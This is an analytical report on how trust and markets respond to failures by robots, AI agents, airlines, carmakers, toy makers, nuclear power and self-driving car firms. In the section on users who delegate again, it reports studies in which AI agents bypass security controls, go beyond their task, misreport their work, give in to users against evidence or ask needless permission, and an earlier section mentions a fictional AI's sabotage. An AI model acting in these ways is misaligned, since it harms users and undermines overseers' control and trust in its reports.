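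In the second study, the researchers named the assistant and also widened the group from assistants to all of humanity. The wider group may explain the result by itself, so the study doesn't show that naming the assistant protected other humans from blame. Few people would revise their opinion of humanity after reading a paragraph about one bad colleague. They know far less about AIs in general, so the same paragraph about an AI is a larger part of their evidence, and the formula in the earlier example predicts a larger change.

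Manoli and colleagues conclude that people judge AIs more harshly than humans, but in their experiment opinions of AIs started higher as well as falling further. Even after reading about Ezal's sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to behave badly (3.61) than humans in general (4.15). If consumers have similarly high expectations of household robots, a scandal could lower them considerably and still leave people willing to buy a robot.

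These ratings are also weak evidence that one failure could end an industry. Participants gave them minutes after reading an invented story. The researchers did not ask whether participants would stop using chatbots, and they did not follow up weeks later. The story also didn't name a company, but real news coverage would, and readers might then blame only that company. To test Russell's claim properly, an experimenter would have to tell people about one brand's failure and observe whether they stop paying for its competitors' products.

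The belief that AIs are alike is also partly correct. If several companies build products on the same model, a dangerous flaw in one product is a good reason to worry about the others. It is a weaker reason to worry about products built on a different model, although models trained in similar ways may share flaws. Customers rarely know which model a product uses, so they can hardly be expected to know which other products to suspect.

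### Betting on a robot that has failed

In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured trust by asking people to bet money, whereas psychologists often ask people how much they trust something. The 326 participants watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, they bet $2 on either the robot or a fair coin toss, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. The researchers turned these answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot).

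The first video differed between participants. In some versions the robot failed to grip the bottle and pushed it around, or froze for 15 seconds and gave up. In others it moved smoothly but did the wrong thing, such as throwing away a reusable thermos flask or a stapler, or putting a marker pen in a mug. Other participants saw one of these failures followed immediately by a success, or a success alone. The table shows the change in average score after the first video, with standard errors.

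| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to grip the bottle | −3.40 ± 0.84 | +0.23 ± 0.69 |
| Froze | −2.46 ± 0.87 | +1.60 ± 0.70 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 ± 0.82 | +1.13 ± 0.69 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 ± 0.84 | +0.61 ± 0.69 |
| Threw away a thermos | +0.19 ± 0.90 | +1.93 ± 0.71 |

A success without any failure raised the score by 1.31. If the robot succeeded in the end, an earlier failure made no detectable difference. If it never succeeded, clumsiness and freezing seem to have hurt the score more than choosing the wrong object, though the evidence is weak. The p-value for a difference among the five failures was 0.034, or 0.068 after correction for multiple tests.

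Everyone then watched two more videos in which the robot succeeded. Although the robot had not apologised or explained itself, 95% of participants afterwards bet on it with a confidence of at least 3, and every group's average score was above its starting level.

Those who had first seen only a failure still scored lower than the rest, at 3.88 compared with 4.58. They had also seen fewer successes, so the gap need not mean that they held a grudge. For example, someone might start out giving the machine a 50% chance of success, and hold that belief as firmly as if it rested on two earlier attempts. Bayes' rule would then put her estimate at 60% after one failure and two successes, and at 80% after three successes.

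Trust recovered quickly in this experiment partly because participants had to keep watching the robot. A customer who returns the robot to the shop never sees it succeed afterwards, so her opinion may stay low even if the manufacturer has fixed the problem. A company whose customers cannot easily leave can expect their trust to recover, because they will see the later successes. The stakes in the experiment were also small, since leaving a bottle on a table is far less serious than causing a cat's death.

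### Users who delegate again

Users have more serious failures to forgive with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their behalf. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to list 23 ways agents fail their users. They then recruited 73 people who regularly delegate work to agents. Each participant read five realistic scenarios illustrating different failures and rated, from 1 to 5, how serious each failure was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate to an agent again.

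Willingness to delegate again depended on the type of failure. It was low after an agent bypassed security controls to finish its task, averaging 2.14, or 0.9 points below the ratings for other failures. Participants also rated this failure the most serious, at 4.24, closely followed by exposing private information, at 4.14. They considered it much less serious when an agent wrongly denied having a tool (1.83) or kept asking for permission it didn't need (1.93).

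People who had experienced a failure themselves took it less seriously than those who had only read about it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to delegate again than people who found the failure plausible but had never experienced it. Mittal and colleagues relate this to earlier research in which people gave a risk more weight when they read a description of it than when they learned of it from experience.

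Part of the difference may come from who took part, since people who had stopped using agents after a bad experience were unlikely to be in the study. But if the difference is real, it matters for Russell's argument. Almost everyone who heard about the cat would hear about it from the news. People who had never owned a robot might be frightened off, while existing owners, whose robots had behaved well for years, might be much less alarmed.

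Users who keep delegating may trust the agent less than before. One participant discarded all of an agent's changes and redid the work by hand after discovering that it had gone beyond its task. This person now reviews every change before accepting it, yet was still "somewhat likely" to delegate again. Participants who had experienced a failure most often responded by giving the agent clearer instructions. They often restricted an agent's permissions after it had overstepped its authority, and tended to check its work themselves after it had misreported what it did. The company keeps these customers, but they get less out of the product.

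The study also suggests that the chance of detection, which matters in the reputation models, is lowest for the worst failures, making them the hardest to punish. Across the 23 categories, the failures that participants considered most serious were generally those they thought hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). Only 5 of the 17 people who rated the bypassing of security controls said it had happened to them, though some of the others may not have noticed it. For an agent that gave in to the user against the evidence, the figure was 15 of 17.

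### When a human makes the mistake

Many people will encounter AI through a professional who uses it, and they may not blame the professional and the AI equally for a mistake. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 participants play students choosing courses with an adviser's help. In half of the sessions, the adviser overlooked an invalid choice. Depending on the session, the adviser then found the mistake by consulting a rule book, an AI assistant found it when the adviser asked for a check, or the assistant flagged it automatically. The student always ended up with a valid timetable.

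The mistake nevertheless lowered participants' trust in the adviser and made them less willing to use it again. Their trust in the AI assistant did not change significantly, even though the assistant had caught the mistake.

In a second study, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine being patients during an ultrasound scan for blood clots in the leg. In some versions, the technician made two mistakes and then corrected them. In the combined results of this study and the advising study, mistakes lowered all eight measures of how people saw the human expert but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. The researchers note that they did not test whether the effect was larger for the human than for the AI.

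The AI made no mistakes in either study, so the results don't show that an AI would escape blame for its own failure. They suggest that customers can judge the members of a team separately, at least when they see who made the mistake. This is somewhat at odds with the idea that one failure reduces trust in everything associated with it.

The medical study also found a commercial benefit from a visible safeguard. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 5.71 out of 7 when an AI monitored the scan automatically, and 4.61 when the technician worked without AI. The advising study found no such difference. Any such benefit goes to the clinic that uses the safeguard, and the AI's developer can profit from it only by charging the clinic more.

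Findings differ on whom people blame when a machine is at fault. Manoli and colleagues summarise studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for the same accident, and others in which they blamed an AI less than a human or a company for a harmful decision. In some studies of service robots, people blamed the firm that deployed the robot more than the robot itself. The cat argument depends on people blaming the firm, because the firm is the one with profits to lose.

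### Errors of competence and breaches of values

Most research on trust after failure deals with errors of competence, in which a machine tries to do what its owner wants and fails, as when a robot drops a bottle. The cat argument is about breaches of values. The robot that cooked the cat succeeded at what it was trying to do, but its owner would not have wanted it done.

People do not always recognise the second kind. The robot that threw away the reusable thermos destroyed something useful, much as Russell's robot did, but bets on it did not fall, and 42% of the people who saw the video thought it had done its job. The bets concerned only whether the bottle would end up in the bin, so a viewer who strongly objected to losing the thermos could still have bet on the robot. Some of those who saw the robot put a marker in a mug did suspect that it was disobeying rather than unable to do the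 task.

People also infer bad values from incompetence alone. In the advising study, the adviser's mistake lowered ratings of integrity and benevolence as well as expertise, although nothing in the story suggested dishonesty or ill will. A company cannot assume that customers will see an honest mistake as honest.

Still, the results suggest that breaches of values damage trust for longer. Sabotage by one AI made people expect harm from all AIs, and experienced users were especially reluctant to delegate again after an agent had bypassed security controls. No experiment described here compares the two kinds of failure in the same setting and tracks trust over time, but Bayes' rule gives a good reason to expect a difference.

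Suppose a family is 99% sure that its robot is carefully designed. A carefully designed robot burns dinner on 5% of evenings, and a carelessly designed one on 10%. If the robot burns dinner, the family should still be 98% sure that it is carefully designed, because carefully designed robots burn dinners too. About 13 good dinners would bring the family back to 99%.

Suppose that a careful robot cooks a pet once in a million evenings and a careless one once in a thousand. If the robot cooks the cat, the family's confidence that it is careful should fall from 99% to about 9%, because the incident is a thousand times more likely with a careless design. Each uneventful evening afterwards adds little confidence, since even a careless robot leaves the pets alone on 999 evenings out of a thousand. It would take almost 7,000 such evenings, or about 19 years, to restore the family's original confidence.

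A sharp and lasting loss of trust after one failure is rational when good systems almost never fail in that way and bad ones do so much more often. Errors of competence usually don't meet this condition, but breaches of values often do, which supports Russell's intuition that nobody would give the robot a second chance.

The calculation is different for someone who reads about the cat in a newspaper. If people have used the same model of robot on ten million evenings, a careful design should have led to about ten such incidents and a careless one to about ten thousand. A single incident would then be evidence that the design is careful. Readers seldom learn how many evenings passed without an incident, so they may lose far more trust than the evidence justifies. This overreaction increases the market penalty for failure, but careful companies with many customers suffer it along with careless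 ones.

The same reasoning applies to other companies' robots. Suppose the family's neighbours own a different brand and were also 99% sure of its design. If they think there is a 50% chance that both brands have the same design, their confidence should fall to 54%. If they are certain that the designs are unrelated, it shouldn't fall at all. After a scandal, a careful competitor therefore has a strong incentive to prove that its robot works differently, but it may struggle to do so if customers cannot judge the proof.

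## What accidents did to airlines, carmakers, toy makers and nuclear power

Crashes and recalls have precise dates and the companies' shares trade every day, so economists have been able to estimate what a failure cost the firm responsible. In a few industries they have also looked at the effects on rivals and on sales. Some failures hurt only the firm at fault, others hurt its competitors almost as badly, and many did little financial damage to any company.

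### Airline crashes

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. It compares the return on the company's shares around the day of the news with the return they would normally have earned, given what the whole stock market did. The difference is called the abnormal return. For example, if an airline's shares usually rise and fall by the same percentage as the market, but fall 1.4% on a day when the market rises 1%, the abnormal return is −2.4%.

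Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney used this method to test whether airlines suffer more from crashes that are their own fault. They published the study in 1989, and *The Flight from Equity*, a 1987 article in the American Enterprise Institute's magazine *Regulation*, describes an early version. It covered 56 fatal crashes of American airliners between 1964 and 1979. Pilot error caused 31 of them, and the other 25 were not the airline's fault. After the pilot-error crashes, the airline lost an average of 2.4% of its share value, or $7.3 million per crash. After the others, its share price did not react.

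Mitchell and Maloney estimated that higher insurance premiums accounted for 34% of the loss. They attributed the rest, about $4.8 million per crash, to lost business and goodwill. If they are right, travellers and investors judge fairly accurately who was to blame, even though investigators often take months to publish their findings.

Chalk (1987), in *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, found that an aircraft manufacturer lost $21.3 million on average after a fatal crash that raised doubts about the aircraft's structure. He concluded that lawsuits and regulation could not explain all of this loss.

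A share price reflects what investors expect passengers to do. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, also measured what passengers did, by comparing demand after each accident with the demand expected without it. They found little or no effect before US airline deregulation in 1978, and only weak signs of a response to later crashes. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40 million for an average-sized jet airline, while the average loss of share value in Borenstein and Zimmerman's data was only $4.5 million. These figures are hard to reconcile, because an airline with empty seats still pays for fuel and crew. The estimate of lost demand may be too high.

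Borenstein and Zimmerman are usually more sceptical about market discipline than Mitchell and Maloney, but their numbers are close. If 31 crashes cost $7.3 million each and 25 cost nothing, the average over all 56 is about $4.0 million. The match is rough because the samples differ. They disagree mainly about whether a loss of that size is large enough to matter.

Borenstein and Zimmerman point out that the shareholders' loss is very small compared with the harm. If a crash kills 100 people and each death counts as a loss of $1 million, which is a low figure, the deaths alone cost $100 million, and the shareholders lose less than 5% of that. Their loss is also small by the standards of the reputation models. If the robot maker whose careful business was worth 80 lost 2.4% of its value, it would lose 1.9, less than the 4 it saved in every period in which it was careless.

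Airlines are nevertheless extremely safe, so much of that safety must come from something other than the threat of losing customers. Regulators can ground an airline, insurers can refuse to cover it, and its pilots share the risk of a crash. The *Regulation* article describes market penalties as reinforcing government safety requirements. That is a reasonable reading of a 2.4% loss, but the figure is poor evidence that the penalties could replace those requirements. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein doubt that the penalties even reinforce them. They found large movements in airline shares after accidents, but attributed them to the use of the shares as short-term investments and concluded that they gave airlines no direct reason to improve safety.

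### Why airlines don't advertise their safety

If passengers cared about safety and could see it, some airlines would presumably specialise in it. Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, works out when this would happen. In his model, a passenger chooses the safer of two otherwise identical airlines if the amount she would pay to avoid being in a crash is greater than

(difference in fares) / (difference in crash risk).

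Suppose the safer airline charges $10 more and its risk of a crash is lower by two in a million. Passengers who value avoiding a crash at more than $5 million fly with the safer airline, and the others take the cheaper one. Both airlines do better than they would with equal safety, because they no longer compete only on price.

Airlines rarely mention safety when they compare themselves with rivals, and similar airlines in the same region usually have safety records that statisticians cannot tell apart. Savage's main explanation is that passengers would not notice extra safety and so would not pay for it. Crashes are too rare to reveal much about an airline's safety. An airline with 200,000 flights a year and a crash risk of one in a million per flight will have a crash about every five years. One that is twice as safe will have a crash about every ten years, and a passenger could fly with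 both for most of her life without learning which was safer.

Savage's model also explains why airlines don't let safety fall very far. An airline's expected safety cost per flight is e(S) + (1 − S)D, where S is the probability of a flight without a crash, e(S) is the cost of prevention and D is the cost of a crash to the airline. The total is lowest at the level of safety where a little more prevention costs as much as it saves in expected crash losses. No sensible airline would go below that level, since it would pay more for a worse product. But D leaves out other people's losses, so that level can still be too low.

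### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Airlines kept flying the MAX after the first crash, but regulators around the world grounded it after the second. The American regulator did not allow it back into service until November 2020.

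The crashes cost Boeing many billions of dollars, far more than the losses in Chalk's study, but much of that came from the grounding, which regulators had ordered. Airlines were slow to abandon the aircraft, partly because they had few alternatives. The main competing model, the Airbus A320neo, had a waiting list of several years, and an airline with a fleet of 737s would have had to retrain its pilots and mechanics to switch. Two failures of the same kind in new aircraft did little lasting harm to the demand for air travel, and world air traffic continued to grow in 2019.

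### Recalls of cars and medicines

Recalls are much more common than crashes, so researchers have more cases to study. In *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985), Jarrell and Peltzman used event studies of car and drug recalls to show that shareholders lost far more than the recall itself cost, roughly twelve times as much by one later account. They concluded that the losses were large enough to deter companies from making dangerous products.

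Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in a paper also titled *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, reexamined the evidence on cars and did not find a statistically significant fall in share prices. Results from event studies can be reversed in this way because they can depend on which day the researcher treats as the day of the news and on what else happened to the company that week. *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2009) lists six recall studies, including this one, and the other five all found significant losses.

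A fall in the share price also deters carelessness only if managers expect it and suffer from it. A manager who saves money on brakes this year may have changed jobs by the time the cars are recalled.

Jovanovic, in *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation*, used recalls and share prices to estimate how much a firm's reputation is worth. In his model, buyers interpret a defect as a sign that the firm has not been trying hard enough. The firm's price and value drop after a recall and then rise steadily until the next defect. He estimates that reputation makes up 8.3% of a firm's value, and that the market achieves only 26% of the welfare that would be possible if firms made the best level of effort. The remedy in his model is a tax on recalls combined with a steady subsidy.

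Sales figures show more clearly whom buyers blame. Freedman and colleagues describe two studies from the early 1980s which found that a car recall reduced demand for the recalled model and for similar-sized cars from other manufacturers. Demand for the recalling manufacturer's other models did not fall. Buyers seem to have judged by the type of car, so a recall could hurt a rival's similar model more than the manufacturer's own vehicles of other types.

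### The toy recalls of 2007

The best evidence of damage to a whole industry comes from toys. American regulators announced 82 toy recalls in 2007, up from 38 the year before. About half were for lead, mostly in paint, and 95% involved toys made in China. In an October poll of 2,565 adults, 91% had heard about the recalls and 33% said they would buy fewer toys that Christmas.

Freedman and colleagues studied how recalls affected toy sales, using a consumer panel's records of infant and preschool toys bought between 2005 and 2007. They concentrated on Christmas, when about half of annual toy sales take place. When a manufacturer had recalled a certain type of toy, its sales of that type were about 30% lower than they would otherwise have been. Manufacturers that had recalled nothing also sold about 25% fewer toys than in 2005. The removal of recalled toys from shops can explain little of the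 fall in sales, because 78% of them were no longer on sale when the recall was announced, and parents were also avoiding toys that had not been recalled.

Some of the fall may have had other causes. Toy fashions change every year, the American economy was weakening, and the researchers could not establish from their data how much of the general decline was a response to the recalls. But book sales were flat and video game sales rose by about 43%, so families had not stopped buying presents. In a separate government survey, households with children spent more on toys and games than they had the previous Christmas, and the increase was larger among college graduates (38%) than among others (27%). This may be because parents bought fewer but more expensive toys. If so, the scandal moved some money to sellers who could persuade parents that their toys were safe.

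Manufacturers with recalls did better in their unaffected categories of toy than manufacturers without any recalls. Parents may not have known who made what. Mattel owns Fisher-Price, for instance, so a parent avoiding Mattel could easily have bought a Fisher-Price toy instead. Large companies may also have promoted their unaffected brands. Either way, the incentive to be careful was weaker than the 30% figure suggests, because a big manufacturer could recover some of the loss on its other toys, while small careful ones lost a quarter of their sales. The published version of *Product Recalls, Imperfect Information, and Spillover Effects* (Freedman, Kearney and Lederman, 2012) again reports large losses for manufacturers without recalls.

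Lead paint on toys is a credence quality. The danger of a loose part is obvious as soon as a child chokes on it, but lead does its damage slowly and only a laboratory test can detect it. Once parents had learned that factories across the industry used such paint, they could not tell which toys were safe, so it was sensible to suspect all of them. In 2008 Congress passed a law that cut the permitted level of lead in paint from 600 parts per million to 90. A stricter standard like this helps careful firms as well as children, because it gives parents a reason to trust toys they cannot test.

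### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In September 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) examined whether the scandal also hurt Volkswagen's German competitors, which were not part of the announcement.

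The study combined a model of how buyers choose between cars with a difference-in-differences comparison, which takes the change in one group's sales and subtracts the change over the same period in the sales of a similar group that the event should not have affected. The scandal reduced the annual sales of the other German manufacturers by 34.6%, and buyers valued these manufacturers' cars $2,057 less on average.

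The simple comparison could exaggerate the harm. If buyers who turned away from German cars bought Japanese or American ones, the comparison group gained from the scandal, and the gap between the groups would be larger than the German carmakers' actual loss. A model of buyers' choices helps because it includes this switching. Even if the true loss is considerably smaller than the estimate, it is much larger than any effect in the airline studies, and it fell on firms that shared little with Volkswagen except a country and a reputation for engineering.

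The case also complicates the claim that buyers ignore harm to outsiders. The extra pollution harmed the cars' owners no more than anyone else who breathed the air, yet buyers reacted strongly. Some may have cared about the pollution, but others had more selfish reasons to be angry, such as a lower resale price or being lied to by a company they trusted. They reacted only after outsiders had tested the cars on the road, and by then Volkswagen had been selling the cars for years without any penalty from its customers.

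### Did accidents end nuclear power?

Russell blamed nuclear power's disappointing record on the industry's neglect of containment before Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. The dates in the United States do not fit this explanation well. Utilities there ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, but fewer than five a year from 1975 onwards. They placed their last orders for three decades in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

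Orders collapsed mainly for economic reasons. Electricity consumption grew much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer new power stations of any kind. Reactors were also taking longer to build while interest rates were rising. Delays and higher rates matter a great deal for a nuclear plant because most of the money is spent before it sells any electricity. A dollar borrowed at 5% for six years takes $1.34 to repay, while a dollar borrowed at 12% for twelve years takes $3.90.

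Fear and cost overlap as explanations, however. After Three Mile Island, regulators demanded changes to reactors that were already under construction, which added years and large sums to many projects. Local opposition caused further delays. The accident therefore made a bad investment worse, and probably helped to delay any recovery in orders. Even so, the number of working American reactors rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had ordered earlier. Even the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019, when its owner closed it because it was losing money.

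Germany is the best example of a country where an accident ended the nuclear industry. An opinion article in IPS Journal describes how public opposition after the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan led the German government to shut down all of the country's nuclear plants. The last three closed in April 2023. But Germany had already decided on a gradual phase-out around 2000, after decades of protest. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima, and the accident put an end to that unpopular extension.

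Other countries responded differently to the same accidents. Most of France's reactors began operating after Three Mile Island, many of them after Chernobyl. China stopped approving new reactors after Fukushima, then resumed and went on to build more than any other country. Japan shut down all its reactors for a time and has since restarted more than a dozen. If the accidents had determined what countries did, the responses should have been more alike. Governments that wanted nuclear power for energy security or industrial policy and could finance it cheaply generally kept it.

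The nuclear industry did not lose its market in any of these countries the way Russell's robot makers do. Households buy electricity without knowing which plant it comes from, so they cannot easily refuse nuclear power as customers. Their fear affected the industry through elections, protests and regulators. Political penalties can be much harsher than a boycott, since a government can close careful operators along with careless ones. But they depend more on a country's politics than on how badly any company behaved.

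### Genetically modified food

Genetically modified food lost public trust without a comparable accident. The IPS Journal article reports that confidence in biotechnology was high in the early 1990s, but that European countries were considering bans by the end of the decade. In the United States, 37% of people considered genetically modified food safe in 2014 and 27% in 2020, although about 88% of scientists in one survey thought it was safe. The drop may be partly because the 2020 poll let people answer that they did not know enough to say.

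The article argues that trust in a technology depends on whether people think it is safe, useful and responsibly managed, and on their confidence in the institutions behind it. Europe's response to genetically modified food fits this well. In 1996 the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people, after years of assuring them that beef was safe. When genetically modified foods reached the shops soon afterwards, people trusted official assurances less than before. The first crops also offered shoppers very little, because traits such as resistance to weedkiller helped farmers but didn't make food taste better, and shoppers could easily buy ordinary food instead.

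American shoppers had similar doubts but mostly kept eating the products. Genetically modified varieties make up more than 90% of the maize and soya grown in the United States, and for many years few packets mentioned them. Trust fell but reliance hardly changed, because avoiding these ingredients took more effort than most people were willing to make. European supermarkets removed them from their own-brand products, so shoppers there could avoid them without effort.

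### When the damage spreads

Whether competitors lose or gain from a failure depends first on how similar people think the products are and where disappointed customers can go. Suppose five firms have 100 customers each, and one loses 40 after a scandal. If 30 of them go to the other four firms and 10 leave the market, each competitor gains 7.5 customers, and it ends up with fewer customers only if the scandal also frightens away more than 7.5 of its own. If a good alternative outside the industry means that only 10 of the 40 go to competitors, each gains just 2.5, and losing 3 of its own customers leaves it worse off.

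Air travel is at one end of this range. One pilot's error is little evidence about other airlines' pilots, and someone who has to cross an ocean has no real alternative to flying. Toys are near the other end, because the paint was common to the industry and a child will accept a video game instead. Volkswagen's case suggests that the similarity between companies need not be technical. Buyers had grouped German carmakers together long before the scandal, which had presumably helped those companies sell cars.

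The type of harm matters too. Psychologists call the fear of involuntary, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic harm "dread". Road accidents kill around 40,000 Americans a year without turning people against cars, but Three Mile Island turned many people against nuclear power even though no one is known to have died from its radiation. People who dread a harm object to any possibility of it, so they are less interested in a particular operator's safety record. Dread also makes voters more likely to demand that a government act against every operator.

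People who trust a regulator can rely on it to separate safe products from dangerous ones. Passengers could return to the 737 MAX without understanding its software because they believed somebody competent had checked it. The American regulator had, however, damaged its own standing by certifying the aircraft and then grounding it later than China and Europe did. When people doubt the regulator, as many Europeans did after mad cow disease, they can stay safe only by avoiding the whole category of product.

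Which companies buyers punish for a harm depends on what they can trace it to. If they can trace it to one company's conduct, they can punish that company and spare the rest, as the market seems to have done after pilot-error crashes. If they can trace it only to a shared material or method, every company that uses it suffers. Harm that nobody can trace goes unpunished. People with asthma, for example, could not have known that a Volkswagen had caused a particular bad day.

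If a household robot cooked the cat, several of these conditions would hold. Most buyers would know nothing about how brands differed, they could easily go back to cooking for themselves, and no established regulator could assure them that other robots were safe. Careful manufacturers would therefore have good reason to fear losing sales as toy makers did, especially while the product was new. But even the toy makers lost only about a quarter of their Christmas sales in one category in one year, far less than it would take to put them out of business.

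## What crashes did to self-driving car companies

A self-driving car is the closest thing on the market to Russell's domestic robot. It moves among people, it can seriously harm them, and bystanders can usually see whose car it is. Since 2018, failures by three American companies have made national news, including one that killed a popular cat. Unlike Russell's robot, which harms the family that bought it, these cars mostly endanger pedestrians and road workers, so a passenger may have no complaint when the car hits someone else.

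### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. The road was dry and lit, and an operator sat in the driver's seat.

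The car detected Herzberg about six seconds before hitting her, but Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking, KQED reported. Uber's system failed to classify her consistently as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian, and predicted her path wrongly. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Like the designers of Russell's robot, Uber's engineers had left out something any human driver knows, in this case that people jaywalk.

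Uber stopped all its road tests immediately after the crash, and Arizona's governor barred the company from the state's roads eight days later. Two months later Uber closed its Arizona operation, though METRO Magazine reported that it still planned limited testing in Pittsburgh and California. It resumed tests in Pittsburgh that December. In April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's investment fund agreed to invest $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit, which they valued at $7.25 billion.

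Uber handed its self-driving unit to the start-up Aurora in December 2020 in exchange for shares. By then the pandemic had sharply reduced its ride business. Its rival Lyft sold its own self-driving unit the following April, although Lyft's cars had not killed anyone. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 because profits seemed too far away. The crash halted Uber's testing for most of a year, but the expense of the technology explains its exit at least as well.

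Other companies suffered little. Toyota and the chip maker Nvidia temporarily suspended their road tests, but SoftBank and Honda committed about $5 billion to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, before the end of 2018. That December, Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a paid service in the Phoenix suburbs, including Tempe, where the crash happened. A year after the crash, Insurance Journal (2019) reported a survey in which only 19% of people said they would be comfortable putting family members in a fully self-driving car, yet 55% expected most cars to be able to drive themselves by 2029.

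Investors had some reason to treat the death as evidence about Uber alone. Uber's cars had driven around 3 million miles. About one person dies for every 85 million miles driven on American roads, so a fleet as safe as the average driver would have had less than a 4% chance of killing someone in that distance. The death was therefore fairly strong evidence against Uber's design, but much weaker evidence about Waymo, whose cars used different software and had driven more than 5 million miles without a death, although that was too few miles to prove them safe.

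### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. According to Cruise, the car then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her forward about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but the car did it here because it did not detect the person underneath.

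Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate Cruise's response to the crash. According to the firm's report, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on 3 October. At that meeting, Cruise's staff played a video over a poor internet connection and did not mention the dragging. They also left it out of the account they gave journalists, and did not correct that account later. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

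According to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024), the law firm found no intentional deception. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and a hostile attitude to regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. That is a reason to be cautious about the finding on intent. The finding that Cruise failed to volunteer the worst fact is harder to doubt, because it embarrasses the clients who paid for the report.

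Within days of the suspension, Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. It recalled 950 cars, its chief executive resigned, and it laid off about a quarter of its staff. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, opened investigations, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise eventually paid about $2.1 million in penalties to federal and state authorities. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis (driverless taxis), after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business.

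Much of that competition came from Waymo. Cruise's failure brought Waymo some weeks of extra scrutiny but also removed its main competitor. The Independent's *Driverless Waymo taxis blocked from working in new cities after accidents* (2024) reports that in February a San Francisco crowd burned a Waymo car, Waymo issued its first recall, and a state commission suspended its expansion plans for up to 120 days. The commission approved the expansion on 1 March. Waymo was providing 50,000 paid rides a week by May and 100,000 by August, and it raised $5.6 billion in October.

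### Waymo and the cat

On 27 October 2025, a Waymo car in San Francisco's Mission District killed KitKat, a cat who lived in a corner shop and was well known in the neighbourhood. Waymo said the cat had run under the car as it was pulling away, and promised a donation to an animal charity. Neighbours built a shrine, and a city supervisor called for letting local voters decide whether to allow driverless cars.

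KitKat's death is the closest real event to Russell's story, and Waymo grew faster after it. Less than four weeks later, the DMV allowed Waymo to operate across the whole Bay Area and nearly all of Southern California (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). Waymo offered driverless rides in five cities at the time. By September 2026 it served 14, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). KitKat's death differed from the fictional one in ways that favoured Waymo. The cat belonged to a shopkeeper, not the passenger, and human drivers often run over cats, so the death was little evidence that Waymo's cars were unusually dangerous.

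More serious failures followed, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists many of them. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past school buses with their stop signs out. In January 2026 one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo says the car had braked from 17 miles per hour to under 6. In May Waymo recalled 3,791 cars that might drive into flooded roads. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) describes the June recall of 3,871 cars, which followed at least 13 incidents in which cars drove onto closed sections of freeway.

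A recall hurts Waymo much less than it hurts a carmaker. The company owns its whole fleet and can change the software, so no customer receives a letter or has to visit a garage. Many riders probably never hear about the recall.

Losing access to roads is more expensive. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May, before the June recall. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses state data that show the effect.

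| Period in 2026 | Waymo rides per week in California |
|---|---|
| April (peak) | 330,400 |
| June | about 315,000 |
| July and August | about 288,000 |
| September | about 357,000 |

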